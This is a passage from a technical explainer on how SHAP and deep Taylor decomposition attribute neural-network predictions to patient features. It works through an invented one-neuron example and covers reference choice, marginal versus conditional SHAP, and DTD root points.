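# SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition: How Two Ways of Explaining Neural Network Predictions Differ and When They Disagree

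## What an attribution is and why clinical models are given one

SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) are two methods for explaining the predictions of a trained neural network. Each takes the network and a single input, such as one patient's record, and returns a number for each item's contribution to the prediction, such as how much age or blood pressure contributed to the predicted risk. These numbers form an attribution. SHAP computes each number by comparing the network's output with and without the item and averaging the difference over all combinations of the other items. DTD starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and do not change the network. They can give different numbers for the same patient and network, and it is then unclear which,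 if either, a doctor should rely on.

### The patient table and the network

Data for clinical risk prediction usually come as a table with one row per patient and one column per feature. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, uses a typical example with 1,189 records from five hospital systems and 11 features. Some columns hold measurements, such as age in years or cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre. Others hold yes or no, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain, and a few hold categories, such as four types of chest pain. Another column records the outcome that the model has to predict from the rest, in this case coronary artery disease.

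Researchers rarely feed such columns to a network unchanged. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (Ganeshan and Magesh, 2026) reviewed 69 studies, which usually rescaled each continuous column to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and coded yes/no and category columns as zeros and ones. A zero then means "average" in the age column and "no" in a yes/no column, and a patient younger than average has a negative value for age. This matters because both methods depend on what counts as a neutral value, and DTD has different rules for inputs that can be negative.

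A feedforward network turns a row of the table into a prediction by way of neurons arranged in layers, with numbers flowing in one direction only, from the inputs to the output. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function in most of what follows is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Neuron j therefore computes

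xⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

where the xᵢ are the numbers coming in, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit the known outcomes.

For a yes/no outcome, the network first produces a raw score s, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts into a probability. Raw scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Raising the score from 0 to 1 therefore adds 23 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7, so the same feature can look large on one scale and small on the other. Papers differ in which scale they explain, so anyone comparing two attributions has to check this first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the raw score, while Padmanabhan and colleagues explain the probability.

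A network small enough to work through by hand will serve for the calculations in later sections. It is invented, and nobody fitted it to data. It has one neuron, with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of zero:

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)

Here x₁ is scaled age, x₂ is scaled stroke severity, and x₃ is 1 if the patient is treated and 0 if not. The output is a raw score, and a higher score means a worse expected outcome. The patient has the values (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Without treatment, the same patient would get 3. A treated patient with the same severity but a scaled age of 1 would get 0. A scaled age of 0 would also give 0, because the ReLU replaces negative values with 0.

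### What the scores add up to

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, gave additive attributions their general form. There is a starting value φ₀ and one score φᵢ for each feature, and together they approximate the model's output:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Padmanabhan and colleagues give a clinical example in which the average risk in a population is 10 percent and one patient's predicted risk is 15 percent. Age might add 2 percentage points, blood pressure might add 4 and current medication might subtract 1, which together account for the 5-point difference.

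When the scores add up exactly, the attribution satisfies completeness, called conservation in the DTD literature. The total depends on the method. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the starting value. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), which introduced DTD, requires the scores to add up to the whole output.

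Many different sets of scores can add up to the output, so the correct sum does not determine the individual scores. Montavon and colleagues show this with two crude rules, one that splits the output equally among all inputs and one that gives everything to the first input. For the invented patient, the first rule gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the second gives (1, 0, 0). Both sum to 1, but neither is informative about the network. A more natural idea is to multiply each input by its weight, which gives (2, 1, −2) and also sums to 1. But if age contributes 2, setting age to zero should lower the output by 2. The output falls by only 1, from 1 to 0, because the ReLU cannot go below zero. The network alone does not determine whether age contributes 2, 1 or something else. That requires further rules for dividing the output, and SHAP and DTD use different ones. Sarpong and Commey make the general point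 that every method of this type depends on choices about what to compare with and what to divide, and that no method is free of assumptions.

### Why clinicians want an explanation

A network with thousands of weights may predict well while nobody can see from the weights what it relies on. That is a practical problem when the prediction bears on treatment. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, expect such systems to advise human clinicians and not to act alone, so a clinician needs some basis for accepting or rejecting a particular piece of advice. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, add that clinicians have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, whether or not the law demands it. (They note that lawyers dispute whether European data protection law contains a right to an explanation.)

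Developers also use attributions to catch models that make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on marks specific to particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. An attribution that gave those marks high scores would reveal the problem. Attributions can only do this if they reflect what the network computes, which is why disagreement between two methods matters.

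### One patient, all patients, and causes

The attributions discussed so far are local, meaning that each set explains one prediction for one patient. Clinical papers often print a global ranking of features, made by aggregating the individual attributions over the whole dataset. Padmanabhan and colleagues show both for the same heart-disease model, which is not a neural network but a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). For patient 22, SHAP gave −0.15 to chest pain type and +0.14 to the ST slope, a feature of the exercise electrocardiogram. Over all patients, fasting blood sugar and the resting electrocardiogram had scores close to zero.

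A feature that ranks low globally can still be important for a given patient. It may matter greatly in a small subgroup and hardly at all elsewhere, so the global ranking hides its importance. Two methods can also agree on the global ranking but disagree on individual patients, because the individual differences can cancel out in the aggregate. Clinical studies nonetheless usually report the global ranking. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a June 2026 review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported some explanation. Most used it to rank features overall, and few connected it to a treatment decision or a risk threshold.

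Neither a local score nor a global ranking measures a causal effect. In the invented network, changing treatment from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3 because the formula gives treatment a weight of −2. Whether this means that withholding the treatment would harm the patient depends on how that weight came about. If doctors had given the drug mainly to patients who were likely to recover anyway, a network trained on their records could give treatment a negative weight even if the drug did nothing.

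In a well-known real case, which Padmanabhan and colleagues also describe, a risk model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. Their risk was lower because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An accurate attribution for that model would show that asthma lowered its predicted risk. This would describe the model correctly and help warn its developers, but it would be dangerous to use as a guide to care. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which are even more rarely true. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, an April 2026 review of fertility models, warns of a strong temptation to read attributions as causal when the data are observational.

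### Three ways to disagree

Two attributions for the same prediction can differ in sign, ranking or magnitude. They differ in sign when a feature raises the output according to one and lowers it according to the other. They differ in ranking when they order the features differently by absolute score. They differ in magnitude when their scores are unequal, which can happen even if the signs and ranking match, as with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.15, 0.05).

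These distinctions match what practitioners look at. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used attributions in their daily work. Of these, 21 counted a different set of top features as a disagreement, 19 counted opposite signs on the top features, and 18 counted a different order among them. Almost none were troubled by unequal magnitudes, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Although none of the 25 worked in a hospital, the reasoning about magnitudes also applies to clinical models. If one method divides up the whole output and another divides up a difference from the average, their scores should be expected to differ. Comparing magnitudes is informative only when the totals are the same or the analyst has rescaled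 them.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also explained the prediction for patient 22 with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of the patient. LIME gave the ST slope +0.19 and chest pain type −0.02. The signs match those from SHAP, but SHAP ranks chest pain type above the ST slope, while LIME ranks it far below. A doctor using the SHAP scores would name the type of chest pain as the main reason for the low predicted risk, while one using the LIME scores would name the absence of chest pain during exercise, which scored −0.13.

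A difference in sign is harder to accept, especially for a feature such as treatment, because the two explanations then disagree on whether the treatment lowers or raises the predicted risk.

### Where the two methods come from

SHAP comes from game theory. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) credits Lloyd Shapley with introducing, in 1953, a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this value as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Lundberg and Lee list three earlier methods that also applied Shapley's equations to models. They added to this work by placing six existing methods in one class, proving that only the Shapley values in that class have three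 properties they considered desirable, and supplying faster ways to estimate those values.

One of the six was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family to which DTD belongs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels led a trained classifier to its decision. Each pixel gets a score, called its relevance. A positive score is evidence that the object is present, and a negative score is evidence against. The paper defined LRP by constraints, chiefly that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and many rules for passing relevance back through the network satisfy them. Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on LRP, thought the choice among these rules had been mostly heuristic. In a preprint of December 2015, published in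 a journal in 2017, they derived DTD's rules from a Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation, at each neuron. They also wanted no score to fall below zero, which LRP in general does not require. They tested the method on images but presented it as suitable for any input that a network can process.

Researchers have since come to use the two families on different kinds of data. According to *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026), Alzheimer's researchers mainly use SHAP and LIME for tables, and LRP and another image method, Grad-CAM, for brain scans. Padmanabhan and colleagues left LRP out of their primer because they regard it as an imaging method. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, an April 2026 review of 36 studies that covered both images and tables, found that about 21 used SHAP and that LRP was among the less common methods.

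SHAP is by far the most common way to explain models of tabular patient data in some specialties, but not in others. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a February 2026 review, 21 of the 22 studies that explained their models used SHAP. But *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, from August 2026, found that of 61 studies with some explanation, 45 used plain feature-importance rankings and only 9 used SHAP. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, from October 2026, found an explanation in only 16 of 169 kidney disease studies, 7 of them with SHAP. By comparison, DTD is rarely applied to tabular patient data, although a 2020 study of stroke patients used it alongside SHAP.

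## How SHAP computes its scores

SHAP treats features as the players in a game. This requires a value function, v, where v(S) is the model's output when the features in a subset S are present and the others are absent. Researchers disagree about what "absent" should mean, and the scores depend on the definition used, but the formula for the scores is the same in every case.

### The formula and a worked example

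With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1).

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to S, which is how much the output changes when i joins the features already in S. The first bracket is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey explain by supposing that the features arrive one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that the features arriving before i are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

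The invented network from the previous section, output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃), has three features, which gives eight subsets and six orders. The simplest value function fills in each absent feature from one fixed record, the reference. Here the reference is (0, 0, 0), which stands for an untreated patient of average age and stroke severity. The prediction to explain is for a patient with the values (2, 1, 1).

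| Features taken from the patient | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| age | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| severity | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| treatment | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| age, severity | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| age, treatment | (2, 0, 1) | 0 |
| severity, treatment | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| all three | (2, 1, 1) | 1 |

The next step is to add the features in each of the six orders and record how much each one changes the output. For example, adding severity first raises the output from 0 to 1, adding treatment next lowers it back to 0, and adding age last raises it to 1 again. That order gives severity 1, treatment −1 and age 1.

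| Order of arrival | Age | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, severity, treatment | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| age, treatment, severity | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| severity, age, treatment | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| severity, treatment, age | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| treatment, age, severity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| treatment, severity, age | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the averages do too. The rows differ because of the ReLU. Treatment lowers the output from 3 to 1 when it is added after age and severity, but it changes nothing when it is added first, because the output is already zero and can't go lower. The previous section left open whether age contributes 2, 1 or something else. With this reference, SHAP gives age a score of 4/3.

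### Four axioms and one solution

The argument for averaging over orders is that no other rule satisfies four axioms at once. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none, which is completeness. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same marginal contribution to every subset. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the output. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For instance, an average of two networks gets the average of their scores.

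Shapley proved the uniqueness result in 1953, and Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. It starts with simple value functions that equal 1 if every feature in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies and get 0. Those inside are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so in a group of three each gets 1/3. Any value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so by linearity its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

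For the invented patient, each of the eight outputs in the first table is the sum of whichever of these five amounts apply: 2 when age is present, 1 when severity is present, −2 when age and treatment are both present, −1 when severity and treatment are both present, and 1 when all three are present. SHAP divides each amount equally among the features involved, so age gets 2 − 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, as before, and treatment gets −1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = −7/6. Treatment's whole score comes from interactions, because with this reference, treatment alone does not change the output.

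Lundberg and Lee stated the uniqueness result differently, using three properties: local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every subset rises or stays the same, its score must not fall). They wrongly held that symmetry follows from these three. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, a rule that adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over orders. For the invented patient, the order age, severity, treatment gives (2, 1, −2). This rule has all three properties, yet it can give different scores to two features with identical roles. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a mathematics thesis, identifies the faulty step in the original argument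 and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. The correction does not change the SHAP scores.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. In one story, a sickness score was 5 if a person had only fever or only cough, 2 if they had both, and 0 if they had neither. For someone with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is 1. Online participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME, and in a second story, about prize money, SHAP also did better than DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. These were small puzzles with two or three inputs, so they provide little evidence about how doctors read scores for a clinical model. Researchers also dispute whether the axioms are the right ones for explanation.

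### Changing the reference

The uniqueness theorem applies once the value function is fixed, so it does not help in choosing one. Suppose the reference for the invented patient is (1, 1, 0), an untreated patient one standard deviation above average in both age and severity. The output for this reference is 2. Adding the patient's age raises the output by 1, whichever features are already present. Adding treatment lowers it by 2. Adding severity changes nothing, because the patient and the reference have the same severity. The scores for age, severity and treatment are therefore 1, 0 and −2. They add up to −1, which is the patient's output of 1 minus the reference output of 2.

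The network and the patient are the same as before, and the weight on severity is still 1. The score for severity has dropped from 5/6 to 0 because the patient is now compared with someone whose stroke was just as severe. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the model does not use a feature or that the patient and the reference have the same value for it.

Order no longer matters with this reference because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ is at least zero in all eight mixtures. The network is therefore linear across them, and in a linear model, each input's score against a single reference is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference value.

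Sundararajan and Najmi consider being able to choose the reference useful. Someone refused a loan gains little from learning that their age counted against them, and using a reference of the same age removes age from the explanation. A doctor could compare a patient with someone of the same age and sex to highlight factors that treatment might change.

The same freedom causes problems when people choose the reference without thinking. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the group that developed SHAP, gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the reference for each. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the table codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes men as 1 and the weights change to keep every prediction the same. Using the average of each column as the reference removes this discrepancy,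 but the reference is then half male and half female, which describes no patient. The same issues arise with the many yes/no columns in clinical data.

### One reference, many references, or matched ones

No single patient record is obviously neutral, so analysts commonly use a background sample. The marginal version of SHAP, also called interventional, computes v(S) by keeping the patient's values for the features in S, filling in the others from each background record in turn, and averaging the outputs. "Marginal" here refers to the overall distribution of the absent features, not to marginal contributions. The starting value is the average output over the background sample.

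Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) that the marginal scores are the average of the single-reference scores over the background records. If the background sample is the two references already used, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the invented patient's scores are 7/6 for age, 5/12 for severity and −19/12 for treatment. They add up to zero because the patient's output of 1 equals the background average. A patient with an average prediction can therefore have large scores that cancel out.

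The composition of the background can change the scores considerably. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a network on survey data from 14,407 people to predict death within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for most of his high predicted risk when the background was the general population. Neither mattered much when he was compared with men over 60, and his risk no longer looked alarming. The second comparison is closer to the one a doctor would make.

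The conditional version, also called observational, averages the output only over people who match the patient on the features in S. If S contains an age of 80, the conditional version fills in severities typical of 80-year-olds, while the marginal version fills in severities from the whole background. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally and proposed the marginal calculation as an approximation that assumes independent features. The two versions agree when the features are independent, because knowing one feature then reveals nothing about the others.

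Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how the two versions differ when inputs are dependent. Their example is a model that has two yes/no inputs and outputs the first, x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each value occurs half the time. Take a patient with the values (1, 1), whose output is 1 against an average of 1/2. Under the marginal version, x₁ gets the whole difference of 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. Under the conditional version, adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1. Adding x₂ after x₁ changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a score of 1/4, the same as x₁, even though the model ignores x₂.

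Strictly speaking, the axioms still hold here, because x₂ changes the conditional value function. But a reader who knows that SHAP satisfies the dummy axiom would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model uses x₂.

The effect appears in patient data too. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 people with diabetes, using a procedure that kept only three of the ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received conditional scores when they included it in the explanation, because it is correlated with the features the model used.

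Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is correct, not just a convenient approximation. A program's inputs cause its output, so the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it to a given value and leaves the other inputs alone. How the features influence each other in the real world does not affect this calculation. The usual objection is that the marginal version feeds the model impossible records, such as one patient's weight with another's body mass index. Its scores then depend partly on model behavior that the training data never constrained, because no such patients could exist.

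Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another, and measuring how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the effect of setting that feature to its average. The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model used only one of them.

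A clinician who wants to know how a network used a patient's record is in the same position as the loan applicant, so the marginal version is the better fit. The conditional version is also much harder to compute, because few patients in any table match another exactly on several measurements. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which the patient's value is unique in every column. Whichever feature is added first then identifies the patient and is credited with the entire difference from the average, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. The remedies are to accept near matches, assume a particular distribution, or train a second model to estimate the missing values or the expected output. Chen's thesis points out that nobody can check the accuracy of these estimates on real data, because the true conditional averages are unknown.

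A value function also specifies which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the signs of the scores and the most important feature could change depending on whether the explanation was for a model's probability, its log-odds (the raw score) or its final yes/no decision. For the invented patient with reference (0, 0, 0), converting the eight outputs to probabilities before averaging gives scores of about 24 percentage points for age, 17 for severity and −18 for treatment. The ranking by size stays the same, but the treatment score is now only slightly larger in size than the severity score, whereas it was 40 percent larger on the raw scale.

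### Computing the scores when there are many features

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The 11 features in the previous section's heart-disease table have 2,048 subsets. With 100 background records, that makes 204,800 evaluations of the model, which is easy for a small network. Twenty features have more than a million subsets and thirty more than a billion, before counting the background records. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For arbitrary models, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth.

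One alternative is to average over a random sample of orders. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021), in *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*, tested random sampling on a network that classified artificial shapes made of 16 points. Computing the exact scores took 65,538 evaluations per shape. Random sampling gave a rank correlation with the exact scores of 0.95 with 32,000 evaluations, but only 0.54 with 512. Their own approximation, which passes averages and variances through the network, reached 0.69 with 512 evaluations.

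**KernelSHAP** is the sampling method that Lundberg and Lee introduced. It treats the scores as the coefficients of a linear regression. Each subset is one data point, with v(S) as the quantity to predict, and the prediction is the starting value plus the scores of the features present. A subset with |S| of the M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full subset. In practice this means that the regression must match both exactly, which guarantees completeness. Very small and very large subsets count for most. With 11 features, a subset of one has a weight of 1/11 and a subset of five has 1/1,386.

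Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression, run on all subsets, returns the exact Shapley values. With three features, the six subsets between empty and full all have the same weight, 1/3, and for the invented patient with reference (0, 0, 0) the best fit is again (4/3, 5/6, −7/6). The fit is not close, however. For the patient without treatment, adding the scores for age and severity gives 13/6, while the network's output is 3. SHAP scores add up correctly for the full record, but using them to predict the output without one of the features may give a large error.

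KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a random sample of subsets, so its results are approximate and vary from run to run. It works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. The standard version uses marginal values. Chen's thesis compared several sampling methods on tree models. With 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled subset with its complement approached the exact values fastest. With 280 features, methods that allocated more of their samples to the features with the most variable contributions did better.

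**TreeSHAP** explains models made of decision trees and cannot explain neural networks. A tree divides patients by yes/no tests, and each path through it involves only a few features, so the algorithm can account for all subsets of features as it works through the branches, without sampling them. Its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves (end points) per tree and D their depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps, however many features the table has. One version uses a background sample and computes the marginal scores exactly for that sample. A second version instead uses the proportions of training patients that went down each branch, and only approximates the conditional scores. The two versions give different results when features are correlated.

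**Expected gradients**, also known as GradientSHAP, applies to neural networks. It follows a straight line from a reference's feature values to the patient's and measures the slope of the output with respect to each feature at points along the line. It multiplies each feature's average slope by the difference between the patient's value and the reference's, then averages the results over references from the background sample. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features at once, so the number of passes depends on how many points the analyst samples and need not double with each added feature.

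On the line from (0, 0, 0) to the invented patient, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ stays above zero, so the slopes are always 1, 1 and −2 and the scores are (2, 1, −2). Shapley's formula gave (4/3, 5/6, −7/6) because some of its orders pass through records such as (0, 0, 1), where the ReLU outputs zero. Taking more samples will not close this gap, because expected gradients converges to an average of Aumann–Shapley values, a related quantity for inputs that change gradually, which generally differs from the SHAP scores. The difference can be modest. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi give 180 and 36 for the gradual method and 170 and 46 for Shapley's.

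**DeepSHAP** works backwards through the network, using rules from DeepLIFT. At each neuron, it compares a run on the patient's record with a run on the reference. The neuron's multiplier is the difference in its output divided by the difference in the weighted sum of its inputs. Each input's contribution to the neuron is the multiplier times the input's weight times its difference from the reference. In a network with several layers, DeepSHAP multiplies the weights and multipliers along every path from an input to the output, adds up the paths, and multiplies the total by the input's difference from the reference.

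If the reference is an average patient who did receive treatment, (0, 0, 1), the weighted sum rises by 3, from −2 for the reference to 1 for the invented patient, while the output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 1/3, and the scores are 2/3 for age, 1/3 for severity and 0 for treatment. The exact Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because neither age nor severity can raise the output above zero without the other. With the reference (0, 0, 0), the multiplier is 1 and DeepSHAP gives (2, 1, −2), the same as expected gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference, but this one-neuron network is a counterexample. Chen, Lundberg and Lee call the step an approximation. The rule handles the activation function exactly, then divides the result among the inputs as if the neuron were linear.

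DeepLIFT's more careful rule, RevealCancel, groups the inputs by whether they push the sum up or down and computes exact Shapley values for the two groups. For the invented patient with reference (0, 0, 0), the upward group contributes 3 to the sum and the downward group −2. Their Shapley values are 2 and −1. Dividing the 2 between age and severity in proportion to their contributions gives (4/3, 2/3, −1), which is much closer to the exact scores than the simpler rule's scores are. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also found, in a test on a single ReLU with four inputs, that RevealCancel came far closer to the exact values than the simpler rule, and that a modified version did slightly better still.

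The original DeepSHAP of 2017 used the average of the inputs as its only reference. The 2019 version repeats the calculation for each background record and averages the scores. This takes roughly one backward pass per record, whether the table has 10 features or 500. Once the background sample is fixed, the scores have no random variation.

The scores from this faster method can depend on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where all inputs equal 1 and the reference is zero. If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, working backwards layer by layer gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 to each of the others. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 instead. The two networks give the same output for every input, and the exact Shapley value of each input is 1/3 in both.

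## How deep Taylor decomposition computes its scores

DTD approximates the network with a linear function near the patient's values and takes one score per input from that approximation. It does this separately for each neuron, because a single approximation of the whole network rarely works when there are many layers. DTD needs no background sample and never removes a feature.

### One expansion for the whole network

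A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. For a network f, a patient x and a nearby point x̃, it is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ sᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

where sᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at x̃, and ε is the error of the linear approximation. If the output at x̃ is zero, x̃ is a root point and the first term disappears. Apart from the error, the output is then a sum with one term per feature, and the term sᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) is the score of feature i. A feature scores high if its value differs from the root's value and the output is sensitive to it there.

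The root point resembles the reference in SHAP, but the network's output there must be zero, and the point usually differs from patient to patient. Montavon and colleagues look for a root that lacks whatever made the output positive but otherwise differs little from the original input. For a photograph of a building, their example of a good root is the same photograph with the building blurred. They suggest using the nearest root, the point closest to x where the output is zero.

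In the invented network, output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃), the output is zero wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most 2x₃. Many of these points are useless for explaining the patient with values (2, 1, 1). At (0, 0, 1), for example, the weighted sum is −2, so small changes to the inputs don't change the output and all slopes are zero. A Taylor expansion at that point would give every feature a score of zero and leave the whole output of 1 in the error term.

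Points on the boundary, where x₁ + x₂ equals 2x₃, work better as roots. The slopes change abruptly there, and DTD uses those from the active side, which are 1, 1 and −2. The network is linear between the boundary and the patient, so the error is zero and the scores add up to 1. But the boundary contains infinitely many points, and the scores depend on which one is chosen as the root. The root (1, 1, 1) assigns the entire output to age, while (2, 1, 1.5) assigns it all to treatment.

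Montavon and colleagues point out that finding the nearest root for a deep network requires an iterative search, which is slow when the network is large and may miss the best point. The error term is also usually not zero, and it consists mostly of joint effects of several features, which are hard to divide among them. In the journal version of their paper, Montavon and colleagues add that in large image networks, the nearest root often looks identical to the original image, so a viewer learns nothing from the difference between them.

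The slopes can also be erratic. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The slopes of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself. Samek and colleagues also cite a result that the number of jumps in a ReLU network's slopes can grow exponentially with its depth.

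### One expansion per neuron

A single neuron is much easier to expand because a formula gives its roots without a search. DTD first runs the patient's record forward through the network and stores every neuron's activation (its output). It then sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to the network's output and works backwards.

Suppose neuron j has relevance Rⱼ. DTD treats Rⱼ as a function of the activations xᵢ in the layer below, chooses a root point for that function and expands it. Neuron i in the lower layer receives

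Rᵢⱼ = (slope of Rⱼ with respect to xᵢ at the root) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each neuron j has its own root point. A lower neuron usually feeds several upper ones, so its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ. The method repeats this step one layer down at a time until the relevance reaches the inputs.

Montavon and colleagues define three properties for judging an attribution. It is conservative if its scores add up to the output for every input, positive if no score is ever below zero, and consistent if it is both. If every step from one layer to the next has a given property, the whole procedure has it too.

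Consistency also implies that when the output is zero, every score is zero. In the invented network, a treated patient whose scaled age and severity are both 1 has an output of 0, so DTD cannot explain why that patient's output is low. The theory assumes that the output is never negative. If a network outputs the raw score that goes into a logistic function, that score is negative for every patient with a predicted probability below 50 percent, which breaks the assumption.

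Requiring every score to be positive is a strong constraint for medical data. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the model as having no contradictory evidence. That may be reasonable when a network detects an object in a photograph, but a patient's record often contains both values that raise the predicted risk and values that lower it. A method that gives only positive scores cannot show that a treatment lowered the predicted risk.

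### Three rules from three root points

All of DTD's rules for a single neuron come from one calculation. Start at the patient's values and move in a straight line, in a direction v, until the neuron's weighted sum reaches zero. The root is x̃ = x − tv, where t is the distance factor that makes the sum zero. Solving for t and inserting the root into the expansion gives

Rᵢⱼ = [ vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

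The bracketed term is the share of the neuron's relevance that goes to input i. As long as the denominator is not zero, the shares add up to 1 for any direction v, so relevance is conserved. The rules differ only in their choice of v.

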